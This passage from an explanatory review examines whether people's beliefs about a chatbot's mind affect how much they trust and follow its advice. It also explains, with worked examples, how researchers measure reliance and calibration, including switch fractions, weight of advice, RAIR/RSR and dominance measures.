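When a chatbot says "I'm fairly sure that dose is safe," one person may take it as a speaker's claim and another as an instrument's reading. Accounts of stance differ on whether the first person should be more willing than the second to take the tablet.

On the literal reading, people who credit a chatbot with more of a mind should follow its advice more often, as long as they think it equally competent, because a sincere speaker's "fairly sure" is an extra reason to believe the claim. They should also care about the chatbot's motives, since speakers sometimes have reasons to mislead.

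On the instrument view, how far people follow a chatbot's advice should depend only on how accurate they believe it is. Suspecting that it has feelings should not make them trust it more, just as it wouldn't with a blood pressure monitor. Fictionalists should expect much the same, since in Mallory's account users believe an answer only if they have reason to trust the software on such questions. A warmer or more lifelike character should make no difference unless, as Roberts fears, users believe the character just because they like it.

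The prediction from the mixed view is the least specific. Under this view, habits and passing impressions may change what people say about a chatbot without changing what they do with its answers, and the effect may vary by setting.

All of these accounts predict that people will follow a chatbot more if they think it is intelligent, because they will expect its answers to be right. Beliefs that it has feelings, consciousness or intentions are more useful for telling the accounts apart, because they make the chatbot seem more like a speaker but give people little reason to expect it to know a particular fact.

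### Advice about country populations

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested these links with 410 American adults. Each participant answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own.

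The advice really came from people who had answered the questions in an earlier study, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as participants' first answers (62.7%). The advice contradicted those answers on 39% of the 40 questions, and participants switched in 58% of those cases. Their accuracy hardly changed, ending at 63.1%, because they switched from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right.

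Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on 20 other mental states. About half did this before the population questions and the rest afterwards. Ratings averaged 59 for states the researchers group as "intelligence", such as knowing, remembering and reasoning, and 12 for states they group as "experience", such as happiness, fear and guilt. The average for consciousness was 22, and 43% of participants chose the lowest rating.

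People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence switched more often, by about three percentage points for a ten-point higher rating in the fitted model. Higher ratings for experience went with slightly less switching. This link is less certain because its confidence interval came very close to zero, although a Bayesian analysis supported including it. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so as a worse source of facts.

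How conscious people thought the AI was had a very small negative correlation with switching (r = −0.10, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one). The data were roughly 50 times more likely if this belief had no connection with switching than if it had a positive one, but they did not clearly favour no connection over a slightly negative one.

This is evidence against the simplest prediction from the literal reading. But the sample contained few people who firmly believe that ChatGPT is conscious, so we can conclude little about them. Half the participants gave a consciousness rating of 6 or less. Sincerity is also unlikely to matter much for population questions, since a sincere speaker can still be wrong about Colombia's population.

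### Stated trust and actual switching

At the end of the experiment, Colombatto and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice, both on the countries task and in general. People who attributed more consciousness to it reported more general trust (r = 0.25), but they did not switch more often. Attributed consciousness accounted for only about 6% of the variation in general trust. Researchers using only a questionnaire would have concluded that people trust an AI more when they think it is conscious, and might have expected those people to follow its advice more too.

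Colombatto and colleagues see this as a gap between what people say and what they do. They cite earlier work in which making an agent more human-like affected reported trust more than trusting behaviour.

Stated trust did correlate with switching, at 0.58 for trust on the countries task and 0.41 for general trust. The general question covers much more than populations, and a participant might value ChatGPT's advice about a quarrel with a friend but doubt its population figure for Colombia. Trust on the countries task correlated with consciousness at only 0.11, and the Bayesian analysis found no clear evidence of a link. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from the difference in subject matter.

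Rating habits may explain some of the rest. A person who tends to choose high numbers will rate both consciousness and trust highly, but this habit doesn't affect whether they change their answer from "Colombia" to "Germany".

### Why these correlations cannot show a cause

Believing that ChatGPT is intelligent might make people switch. But following its advice might also lead people to think it is intelligent, or something else, such as enthusiasm for new technology, might affect both.

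In the survey, people who often used social AI apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and switched less often. Whatever draws people to these apps could plausibly be a third factor that explains the small negative correlation between attributing consciousness and switching, even if believing an AI is conscious has no effect on how people treat its advice.

There is also experimental evidence that use changes stance. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that repeated exposure to an AI that sought a relationship with its users raised their belief that AI is conscious by 4.9 percentage points and their impression that it seems conscious by 11 points. A single exposure had no detectable effect on the belief. So if heavy users of a chatbot follow its advice and believe it has a mind, their use may have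 caused the belief.

A correlation near zero can also hide a real effect. Colombatto and colleagues point out that people's idea of consciousness seems to combine intelligence, which was linked to more switching, and experience, which was linked to less. Someone who came to see ChatGPT as conscious might trust it more for seeming intelligent and less for seeming emotional, and so follow its advice about as often as before.

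To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change the stance of a randomly chosen group and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, using the short videos described in the previous section. The machine video explained how language models generate text, the tool video explained what they are good for, and the companion video presented them as potential social partners with their own intentions.

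In the first study, the companion video raised attributions of mental states but did not raise trust. On a seven-point scale, people who watched it rated their trust in language models' outputs at 4.31, compared with 4.77 for people who watched the tool video. The other two groups fell in between. The survey by Colombatto and colleagues would lead one to expect the opposite, because people in it who attributed more consciousness reported more general trust.

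A second study, with 604 new participants, measured reliance. Participants watched either a video or nothing, then answered eight difficult two-option questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. With each question they saw a response of about 100 words from "Theta", a fictitious system whose responses the researchers had generated in advance with GPT-4o. Half of the responses gave the wrong answer. Half also contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the Jamaican government has completely banned it.

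The videos made almost no difference to how often people chose Theta's answer. Participants chose it 75.8% of the time with no video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video.

The machine video did affect how people responded to contradictions. Across all groups, agreement with Theta fell from 85% for consistent responses to 62% for contradictory ones. In the machine group, it fell from 87% to 57%. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a language model as a machine may help people stay vigilant. The result fits the instrument view, because erratic readings are a good reason to doubt an instrument, though people also doubt speakers who contradict themselves. The extra doubt was not necessarily useful here, since the contradictory responses were as likely to be right as the consistent ones.

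Participants saw Theta's response before answering, so the agreement figures include people who would have chosen the same option anyway. Someone guessing at random would agree half the time. The researchers also excluded anyone who used language models more than twice a week, so the results may not apply to regular users.

### Beliefs about what a chatbot can do

Chen and colleagues also found that participants who rated language models higher on cognitive capacities, such as knowing and reasoning, agreed with Theta more often. This matches the link between intelligence and switching in the population task.

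At equal ratings for cognitive capacities, ratings for a second group of capacities had no detectable link with how readily people accepted Theta's answers. The researchers call this group "emotional", but in the second study it consisted of free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness. Philosophers say a speaker needs several of these to assert something, so this result is more relevant to the literal reading than most findings about emotion or consciousness.

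Higher cognitive ratings predicted agreement, yet the companion video raised those ratings without clearly raising agreement. A rough calculation shows that the two findings are compatible. In the fitted model, each extra point on the seven-point cognitive scale multiplied the odds of agreeing with Theta by about 1.18. The companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point in the first study, which would multiply the odds by about 1.09 and raise agreement from 75.8% to about 77%. The group's actual figure was 76.6%, plus or minus about five points. Believing that a model is clever may well make people follow it more, but the video changed that belief too little for the study to detect the effect.

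Cues about the quality of a particular answer seem to have clearer effects. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment by Rebholz, Koop and Hütter in which people made numerical estimates and then received advice from ChatGPT. Some saw only a number, some also saw an explanation, and some could ask for one. Explanations and the chance to ask for them both increased the weight of advice, which measures how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Participants gave the advice less weight when the explanation contained signs that it might be poor. They gave ChatGPT's number more weight than their own, whereas people in classic advice experiments often favoured their own judgement.

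The instrument view predicts that last finding, since participants adjusted to evidence about accuracy. The effect of being able to ask questions is harder to interpret, because getting replies may make a chatbot seem more like a speaker, but asking also gives people more control over what they learn.

People can trust a chatbot's competence without thinking of it as human-like. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 interactions between people and language models. Competence predicted trust but not anthropomorphism (seeing the model as human-like). Warmth and cognitive empathy (understanding what someone else feels) predicted both. The warmth finding supports Roberts's worry about likeable characters, but it concerns how people perceived the models and does not show that they acted on what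 the models told them.

### Voices and the word "I"

A voice can also make a chatbot seem more like a speaker. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults put 20 preset questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated language model. Everyone got the same answers, except that some began "Here's what I found" and others "Here's what the system found". About half the participants heard the answers in a computer-generated voice as well as reading them.

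Participants who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They also rated the system as more human-like, by less than one point on a scale with a maximum of 25. But they did not rate it as more trustworthy overall, and they were about as likely as other participants to say they would check its answers elsewhere.

The word "I" did not make the system seem more human-like. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on drugs but merely subjective about careers. This would make sense if participants thought of the answers as coming from a speaker, because people give more weight to a pharmacist's word than to a stranger's opinion about jobs. But the researchers had not predicted opposite effects, so their explanation needs a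 new test.

Participants who saw the system as more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy. The voice made the system seem more human-like but not more trustworthy, though its effect on human-likeness may have been too small to change the trust ratings. The human-likeness score also included a rating of the system's competence, so it would likely correlate with trustworthiness even if seeming human does not increase trust.

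These are ratings of a scripted system from the time of Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, and participants didn't have to act on its answers. The effects may also differ by age. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared the same cues across four generations of American adults. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, gave consistently lower ratings than the others.

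### Beliefs about a chatbot's motives

If users take a chatbot as a speaker, they are likely to care why it gives them advice. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) ran an early test of this by giving people different descriptions of a mental health chatbot before they talked to it (*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*). According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What*, one group was told that the chatbot had no motives and only completed text, another that its training had given it empathy, and a third that it would act nice to sell a service.

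The descriptions were unrelated to the software. Of the 310 participants, 160 talked to GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, and 150 to ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s. Afterwards they rated how much they agreed that the chatbot was trustworthy, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages come from the study's supplementary tables.

| Description | GPT-3 | ELIZA |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | 5.13 | 1.83 |
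| No motives | 4.59 | 1.88 |
| Manipulative | 3.81 | 2.02 |

The difference between the caring and manipulative descriptions is about 0.8 standard deviations for GPT-3, which researchers usually count as large, while the differences for ELIZA are no bigger than expected by chance.

However, the GPT-3 groups may have been judging different conversations. Pat Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who thought the AI was caring were more positive towards it, and that its replies then became more positive too. The description may therefore have raised trust partly by improving the chatbot's replies. ELIZA's fixed rules left less room for this, but its replies were also so poor that describing it as caring could hardly have helped; participants strongly agreed that it often said things that made no sense.

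Many people did not accept the description of the chatbot they were given. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports that only 24% of those told it was manipulative came to see it as malicious.

People can care about a chatbot's motives without taking it literally. For example, a customer can distrust a company's sales software without thinking that the software wants anything. The researchers did not measure whether participants followed the chatbot's advice. Since GPT-3 was far less capable than current models, the size of the effect is now mainly of historical interest.

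### Pretending and believing

None of these experiments directly tested Mallory's idea that users can pretend about the speaker while sincerely believing the answer. A direct test would involve asking people to treat a chatbot as a fictional character, then measuring whether they believe its factual claims. Raising or lowering people's belief that a chatbot has a mind is not such a test, because a person can vividly imagine a mind without believing in one.

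Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, came closer to changing what people thought they were talking to. Before a 15-minute conversation with a Replika companion called Jackie, 46 people read either that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion" or that Jackie drew answers from a database with no mind or emotion behind them. People who read the first description rated Jackie somewhat higher on the potential to feel connected and in step with a user. The descriptions made no clear difference to ratings of Jackie's potential to inspire or fulfil someone. The researchers did not test whether participants believed anything Jackie told them.

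The descriptions may barely have changed how participants saw Jackie. At the end, 12 of the 23 people who had read that it had a deep mind agreed that it was a warm, empathetic entity. If the descriptions had made no difference, the expected number would be about nine, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. If a paragraph of text hardly changes people's stance, an experiment that relies on one could find no change in advice-taking even if stance does affect it.

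Inducing make-believe would raise a further difficulty, because people who hear that a chatbot's pharmacist is a fictional character may expect made-up answers. Researchers would need to give every participant the same information about the software's accuracy and vary only whether they present the pharmacist as a character. If Mallory's account is right, both groups would then follow the advice about equally often.

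### Advice on personal matters

The experiments that measured behaviour used factual questions on topics such as populations and digestion. Colombatto and colleagues note that the capacity for emotion may matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health. For example, someone deciding whether to forgive a brother may want an adviser who knows what it is like to be hurt.

People who turn to AI for emotional support value it for more than seeming human. In interviews for *Generative Confidants* (2026), most participants described the AI they trusted as having both human-like and machine-like qualities. One thought that Claude "actually cares about people". Others valued AI because it seemed objective and unbiased, and some of them thought this was because it isn't human. If a chatbot seemed more human, users like these might trust it more because it seemed to care, but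 less because it seemed less objective.

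## Measuring reliance against correct answers

People's stated trust in a chatbot can differ from what they do with its advice, so researchers measure trust and reliance separately. They also need to know how often the advice was right to judge whether either is appropriate.

### Trust questionnaires

A typical trust questionnaire lists statements about a system, and people mark how strongly they agree with each. The Trust in Automation Scale, which dates from 2000 and covers machines in general, has 12 statements. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use generative AI, McGrath and colleagues tested this scale on current AI applications and made a three-statement version. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy a system was, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system.

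De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, argue that trust scales designed for simpler machines miss some of what happens when a system talks like a person. Their questionnaire, the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI), borrows a distinction from workplace research between emotional trust in a colleague and confidence in the colleague's competence. They drafted eight statements, tested them on GPT-4 in place of human respondents, and then surveyed 1,000 Americans. They dropped two statements, and the other six fell into two groups, which they call "closeness" and "reliance".

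This questionnaire measures "reliance" as an attitude, since nobody observed what respondents did with a chatbot's answers. One statement reads, "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine." Respondents who agreed with it tended to agree with the other statements too, and De Duro and colleagues suspect that some reacted only to its first half. Someone who agrees with the whole sentence might check advice carefully or reject whatever they dislike.

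*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, by Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, presents PT-LLM-8, a questionnaire that asks people to judge a chatbot's qualities rather than their own willingness to rely on it. It covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and compliance with the law. Among 752 users in the United Kingdom, the eight ratings were correlated closely enough to combine into a single score. One reason may be that few users can check details such as how a company stores their data, so they may judge by their general impression of the chatbot.

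None of these scores can show by itself whether trust is calibrated, because no particular accuracy corresponds to a given score. Suppose two people rate their chatbots equally high for truthfulness, but one chatbot answers 95% of its user's questions correctly and the other 60%. The two people can't both be calibrated, even though their scores are the same. Changes in scores are more informative. If ratings fall when a system gets worse, people's trust has some of what Lee and See call resolution, though it may still be too high throughout. Researchers can also ask people how many of the next ten answers they expect to be right, and compare that with how many actually are.

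Trust scores also predict behaviour only roughly. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, trust had a correlation of 0.43 with following the AI's recommendations and accounted for about 18% of the variation. But the correlation was negative within each of the three groups the paper reports separately, so the overall correlation may come from differences between groups rather than from more trusting people following more advice.

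People can also rely on a bad assistant more than their stated trust would suggest. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. A researcher who had only asked about trust would probably have concluded that the assistant's mistakes would do little harm.

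### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Researchers measure reliance by comparing people's answers with the AI's. A user in a judge-advisor experiment might answer 100 two-option questions, each before and after seeing the AI's answer. In this example, the AI is right on 80 questions, and the user's first answer is right on 60.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User first right | 48 | 12 | 60 |
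| User first wrong | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The user never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. The user switches to the AI's answer on 24 of the 32 questions where only the AI is right and on 6 of the 12 where only the user is right. The user ends with 78 right answers: 48 that both got right, 24 corrected by switching, and 6 kept despite wrong advice.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common measures.

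Agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers

Switch fraction = answers switched to match the AI's ÷ answers that first differed from the AI's

The user's final answers match the AI's on 86 questions, so the agreement fraction is 86%. The user and the AI initially disagreed on 44 questions, and the user switched to the AI's answer on 30 of them, so the switch fraction is 30/44, or 68%.

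The agreement fraction overstates the AI's influence, because 56 of the user's first answers already matched the AI's. A higher fraction isn't necessarily better either, since a user who accepted all of the AI's right answers and none of its wrong ones would agree with it 80% of the time.

The switch fraction leaves out answers that already matched, but it counts good and bad switches equally. Another user with the same first answers might also switch 30 times, but on 18 of the 32 questions where only the AI was right and all 12 where only the AI was wrong. This user would have the same agreement and switch fractions but would finish with 66 right answers instead of 78.

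When the answer is a number, researchers usually measure how far people move towards the advice.

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a bridge is 100 metres long, the AI says 200, and they settle on 150. They moved 50 of the 100 metres between their guess and the advice, so the weight is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. Someone who reacts against the advice and changes their guess to 50 metres has a weight of −0.5. The formula gives no result when the first guess equals the advice.

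Researchers who use this measure should check the formula, because published versions differ. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) uses absolute differences, which would give the person who moved away from the advice, to 50 metres, the same 0.5 as the person who moved towards it. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in an appendix, so someone who moved a quarter of the way towards the advice would score 4.

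Even the right formula does not show whether the advice helped. If the bridge is 180 metres long, moving the estimate from 100 to 150 metres cuts the error from 80 metres to 30. If it is 110 metres long, the same move raises the error from 10 metres to 40.

### Three ways to score the same answers

Researchers need the correct answers to judge whether people relied on the AI appropriately. Raees and Papangelis describe three ways to make this judgment, which they call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. The person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The table shows how many of the 100 questions fall into each combination and how each view classifies it.

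| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Questions | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
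| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 48 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view counts a wrong final answer as over-reliance if the AI's advice was wrong and as under-reliance if the advice was right, whatever the user's first answer was. The AI gave wrong advice on 20 questions and the user's final answer was wrong on 14 of them, so the over-reliance rate is 14/20, or 70%. The AI gave right advice on 80 questions and the user's final answer was wrong on 8 of them, so the under-reliance rate is 8/80, or 10%.

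Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view, which uses two rates, both calculated only from questions where either the user or the AI, but not both, was right at first.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

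For the user in the example, RAIR is 24/32 = 0.75 and RSR is 6/12 = 0.50. Over-reliance is 1 − RSR = 6/12 = 0.50, and under-reliance is 1 − RAIR = 8/32 = 0.25.

The two over-reliance rates, 70% and 50%, differ because of the eight questions that both the user and the AI got wrong. The traditional count includes them as errors the user failed to catch. Schemmer and colleagues leave them out, arguing that when the user's first answer, the AI's advice and the user's final answer are the same, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

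The 70% rate is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how many of an AI's errors will get past its doctors, and the 50% rate to a developer who wants to know how often wrong advice makes a doctor abandon a correct diagnosis.

The traditional rate also depends heavily on how much the user knows. Suppose the user had at first correctly answered only 4 of the 20 questions the AI got wrong, and the AI's advice still misled them on half of those 4. They would end up wrong on 18 of the 20, so traditional over-reliance would rise from 70% to 90%, while the appropriateness rate would stay at 50%.

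However, RAIR and RSR miss any harm the AI does by confirming a mistake. The AI confirmed the user's mistake in eight of the 22 final errors. A person who was unsure might have looked the answer up if the AI had not agreed with them.

Raees and Papangelis also give an over-reliance formula that divides the six misled answers by all 44 initial disagreements, for a result of 14%. Three papers could therefore report over-reliance of 70%, 50% and 14% for identical user behavior. These percentages mean little without their denominators.

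### RAIR and RSR belong together

A user who accepts all advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a user who ignores all advice has the reverse, so a user can score high on one rate without using any judgement. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants had a higher RAIR when explanations included examples than when they only showed which features mattered. But participants who saw examples had a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. Reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look like a clear improvement.

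Comparing how often people switch to right advice and to wrong advice shows whether they can tell the two apart. RAIR is how often they switch when the AI is right and they are wrong. One minus RSR is how often they switch when the AI is wrong and they are right. The user in the example switches in 75% of the first cases and 50% of the second, a gap of 25 percentage points. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would have no gap on average.

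In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw no highlighted words had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. This means they switched after 29.6% of the right advice and 28.1% of the wrong advice. They seem to have resisted advice in general and hardly been able to tell good from bad, although Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. Participants' accuracy fell by about 1.6 percentage points after they saw the advice.

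Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict seems to have helped somewhat. Participants who saw the highlights switched their answers 38.9% of the time when the advice was right and 30.6% of the time when it was wrong, and their accuracy rose by about 2.5 points. Both groups found the task very hard. Their first answers were only slightly better than chance, so they had little knowledge to check the advice against.

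Schemmer and colleagues also found that participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR but a lower RSR. Both links were weak, and participants answered the trust questions only after the task, so the advice they received may have affected their trust. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if trust makes people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. This is another reason not to treat a rise in trust scores as an improvement.

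The rates can be very imprecise for one person. In the hotel-review experiment, someone who got half of their 16 first answers right would have only about four cases for each rate, so one different choice would move that rate by about 25 percentage points. Even with 100 questions, the example user's RSR is based on 12 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 75%. Campagner and colleagues make the same general point about rates that use only part of the data.

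Schemmer and colleagues add a yes-or-no test, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The user in the example fails. The AI raised their score from 60 to 78, but accepting all of its answers would have given them 80. Compared with doing that, the user rescued six questions the AI got wrong and spoiled eight it got right. More generally, a user who never changes an answer the AI agrees with beats the AI alone only if

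RSR × (questions only the user first got right) > (1 − RAIR) × (questions only the AI got right).

Here the left side is 0.50 × 12 = 6 and the right side is 0.25 × 32 = 8. With the same RAIR, the user would need to keep at least 9 of those 12 right answers to pass the test. The test gets harder to pass as the AI gets better relative to the user, because the user has fewer AI errors to correct and more chances to replace a right AI answer with a wrong one. Other researchers compare people with the best they could have done with the information they had, which can lead to a different conclusion.

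### Measuring how far an AI sways people

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) developed the dominance view in *AI Shall Have No Dominion* to measure how much an AI influences human decisions. They call harmful influence automation bias and helpful influence algorithm appreciation.

The dominance view's labels can be confusing. "Beneficial" and "detrimental" mean only that the final answer was right or wrong, and "over-reliance" includes giving up one's own answer for a better one. A user who corrects a mistake after receiving correct advice therefore shows "beneficial over-reliance". Most other research defines over-reliance as an error, so a count of it under the dominance view may include decisions in which the user was right to follow the advice.

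In their later framework, Campagner and colleagues measure the amount and direction of influence separately. Dominance strength is the number of changed answers divided by the number of pieces of advice, which is 30/100 = 0.30 for the user in the example. Dominance orientation is the number of changes for the better minus changes for the worse, divided by all changes, which is (24 − 6)/30 = 0.6. The user who switched on 18 good and 12 bad pieces of advice would have the same strength but an orientation of only 0.2, so orientation distinguishes two users whom the agreement and switch fractions could not.

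Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians reading scans, heart traces and endoscopy images. Clinicians and AI agreed on up to 81% of decisions. Another index measured how much closer the clinicians' answers moved to the AI's after they saw its advice. Its highest value, for X-rays, was only 0.27, so much of the agreement must have existed before the clinicians saw any advice.

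Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, try to include the cases that RAIR and RSR leave out, by asking clinicians how confident they are before and after the advice. They count reliance as appropriate in five situations:

- the clinician corrects an error after right advice
- the clinician keeps a right answer after wrong advice
- the clinician reaches the right answer although both were wrong at first
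- both are right, and the clinician becomes more confident
- both are wrong, and the clinician becomes less confident

They then divide by all decisions. This gives credit to someone who doubts an answer that the AI has just confirmed. But the result now depends heavily on confidence ratings. With the same 78 right answers, the user in the example would score 30% if their confidence never changed when the AI agreed with them, and 86% if it always moved in the right direction.

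Across six diagnostic settings with more than 300 medical professionals, appropriate reliance on this definition averaged 28%. Cabitza and colleagues treat anything below 30% as poor. The figure isn't comparable with an over-reliance rate or an accuracy score, because a doctor who is already completely sure of a correct diagnosis can't become more confident when the AI agrees, and so gets no credit for that case.

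Their measure of automation bias also needs careful reading. Let *m* be the number of right answers that people give up after wrong advice, *k* the number they keep, and *N* the number of all decisions. Then

automation bias = log( [*m* / (*N* − *m*)] ÷ [*k* / (*N* − *k*)] ).

The result is zero when *m* equals *k*, or when RSR is 0.50. By this measure, the user in the example has no automation bias, even though wrong advice misled them half the time. The clinicians had negative scores in all six settings, which only means that they kept more right answers than they gave up.

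A matching formula for "self-anchoring bias" compares the wrong answers people keep after right advice with those they correct. It is positive whenever RAIR is below 0.50. Both formulas equal zero when the split is even, but neither shows that an unbiased person would split evenly.

### How researchers use these measures

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final answers. Thirteen reported an over-reliance rate but only eight an under-reliance rate, and one study that reported RAIR did not report RSR. An experimenter who measures only over-reliance can mistake a warning for a success when it has made people less willing to take any advice, right or wrong.

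Raees and Papangelis left out experiments that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy, because none of those shows whether reliance was appropriate. The 22 studies they included therefore probably use stronger measures than reliance research as a whole.

Twenty of the 22 used lay participants, mostly people who do short online tasks for pay. The tasks included medical prescriptions, loan approvals and predictions of whether someone would commit another crime. A person with no training in lending has little chance of spotting a wrong recommendation about a loan, so their RSR may be a poor predictor of how a loan officer would behave. The officer would also have more to lose from a mistake.

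Seven studies simulated the AI, for example by having researchers prepare its advice in advance. Raees and Papangelis worry that people may behave differently with a real system. But simulation lets researchers choose exactly which answers are wrong, and a participant who sees a single line of advice may have no way to tell that it didn't come from a real system. The worry is more serious for chatbots, since real users can ask a follow-up question or challenge an answer, which isn't possible with prepared advice.

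Chatbots raise a further problem for every measure based on correct answers. Nearly all the studies used multiple-choice questions with one correct answer. A chatbot's reply about a headache might give the right dose, leave out a warning about alcohol and recommend an unnecessary visit to a doctor. Someone who takes the tablet and skips the visit has followed right advice and rejected wrong advice from the same reply. Researchers could score each claim separately, but they would first have to decide which claims matter. Raees and Papangelis say that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for such output.

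### Advice before or after a first answer

RAIR, RSR, the switch fraction and weight of advice all require people to give an answer before they see the AI's advice. If people see the advice together with the question, researchers can record only whether the final answer follows the advice and whether the advice was right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe the task in this setting as adhering to correct recommendations and overriding incorrect ones.

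If the user in the example had seen the advice before answering and still given the same final answers, researchers would record 72 cases of following right advice, 14 of following wrong advice, 8 of overriding right advice and 6 of overriding wrong advice. They could calculate the traditional over-reliance rate of 70%, but couldn't tell that the AI had misled the user in only 6 of the 14 cases. A second group working without AI would show roughly how well people do alone, but not which answers a particular person would have got right.

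But asking people for a first answer can make them more critical of the advice or more stubborn. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why their participants corrected so few mistakes. A study with this design may therefore overestimate under-reliance and underestimate over-reliance among people who see advice straight away. Schemmer and colleagues suggest instead predicting each person's first answer with a model built from other people's unaided answers, but they accept that this is also an approximation.

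The traditional over-reliance rate can be calculated in both designs, so researchers could randomly assign people to one or the other and measure how much giving a first answer changes the rate. Only two of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used both designs. The effect may also vary by task. Cabitza and Campagner compared several ways of combining clinicians and AI on MRI scans, X-rays, endoscopy and heart traces, and found that none was the most accurate for all four.

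The design with a first answer fits a doctor who has examined a patient and then asks for a second opinion. RAIR and RSR do not apply to chatbot users who, like the person with the headache, probably had no first answer. Researchers can still measure how often such users act on a wrong answer from the chatbot and how often they reject a right one.

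## Choosing the standard that trust should match

Researchers have to choose a standard before they can say that someone's trust in a chatbot is badly calibrated, because people can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. One user may want to know how accurate it is, another may want to make the best possible decisions with its help, and a third may want to trust it exactly as much as a pharmacist who is right equally often. For some questions nobody can say which answer was right, and critics doubt that any such standard applies to those questions.

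### The model's accuracy

Researchers can compare trust with accuracy by asking people how likely each of a chatbot's answers is to be right, and then grading the answers. They usually score the estimates for both calibration and discrimination.

Expected calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. To calculate it, researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, and average these gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

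Calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which compares every right answer with every wrong one.

AUC = pairs in which the right answer received more confidence ÷ all pairs

An AUC of 1 is perfect, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the AUC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so someone can be far too confident about everything and still score well.

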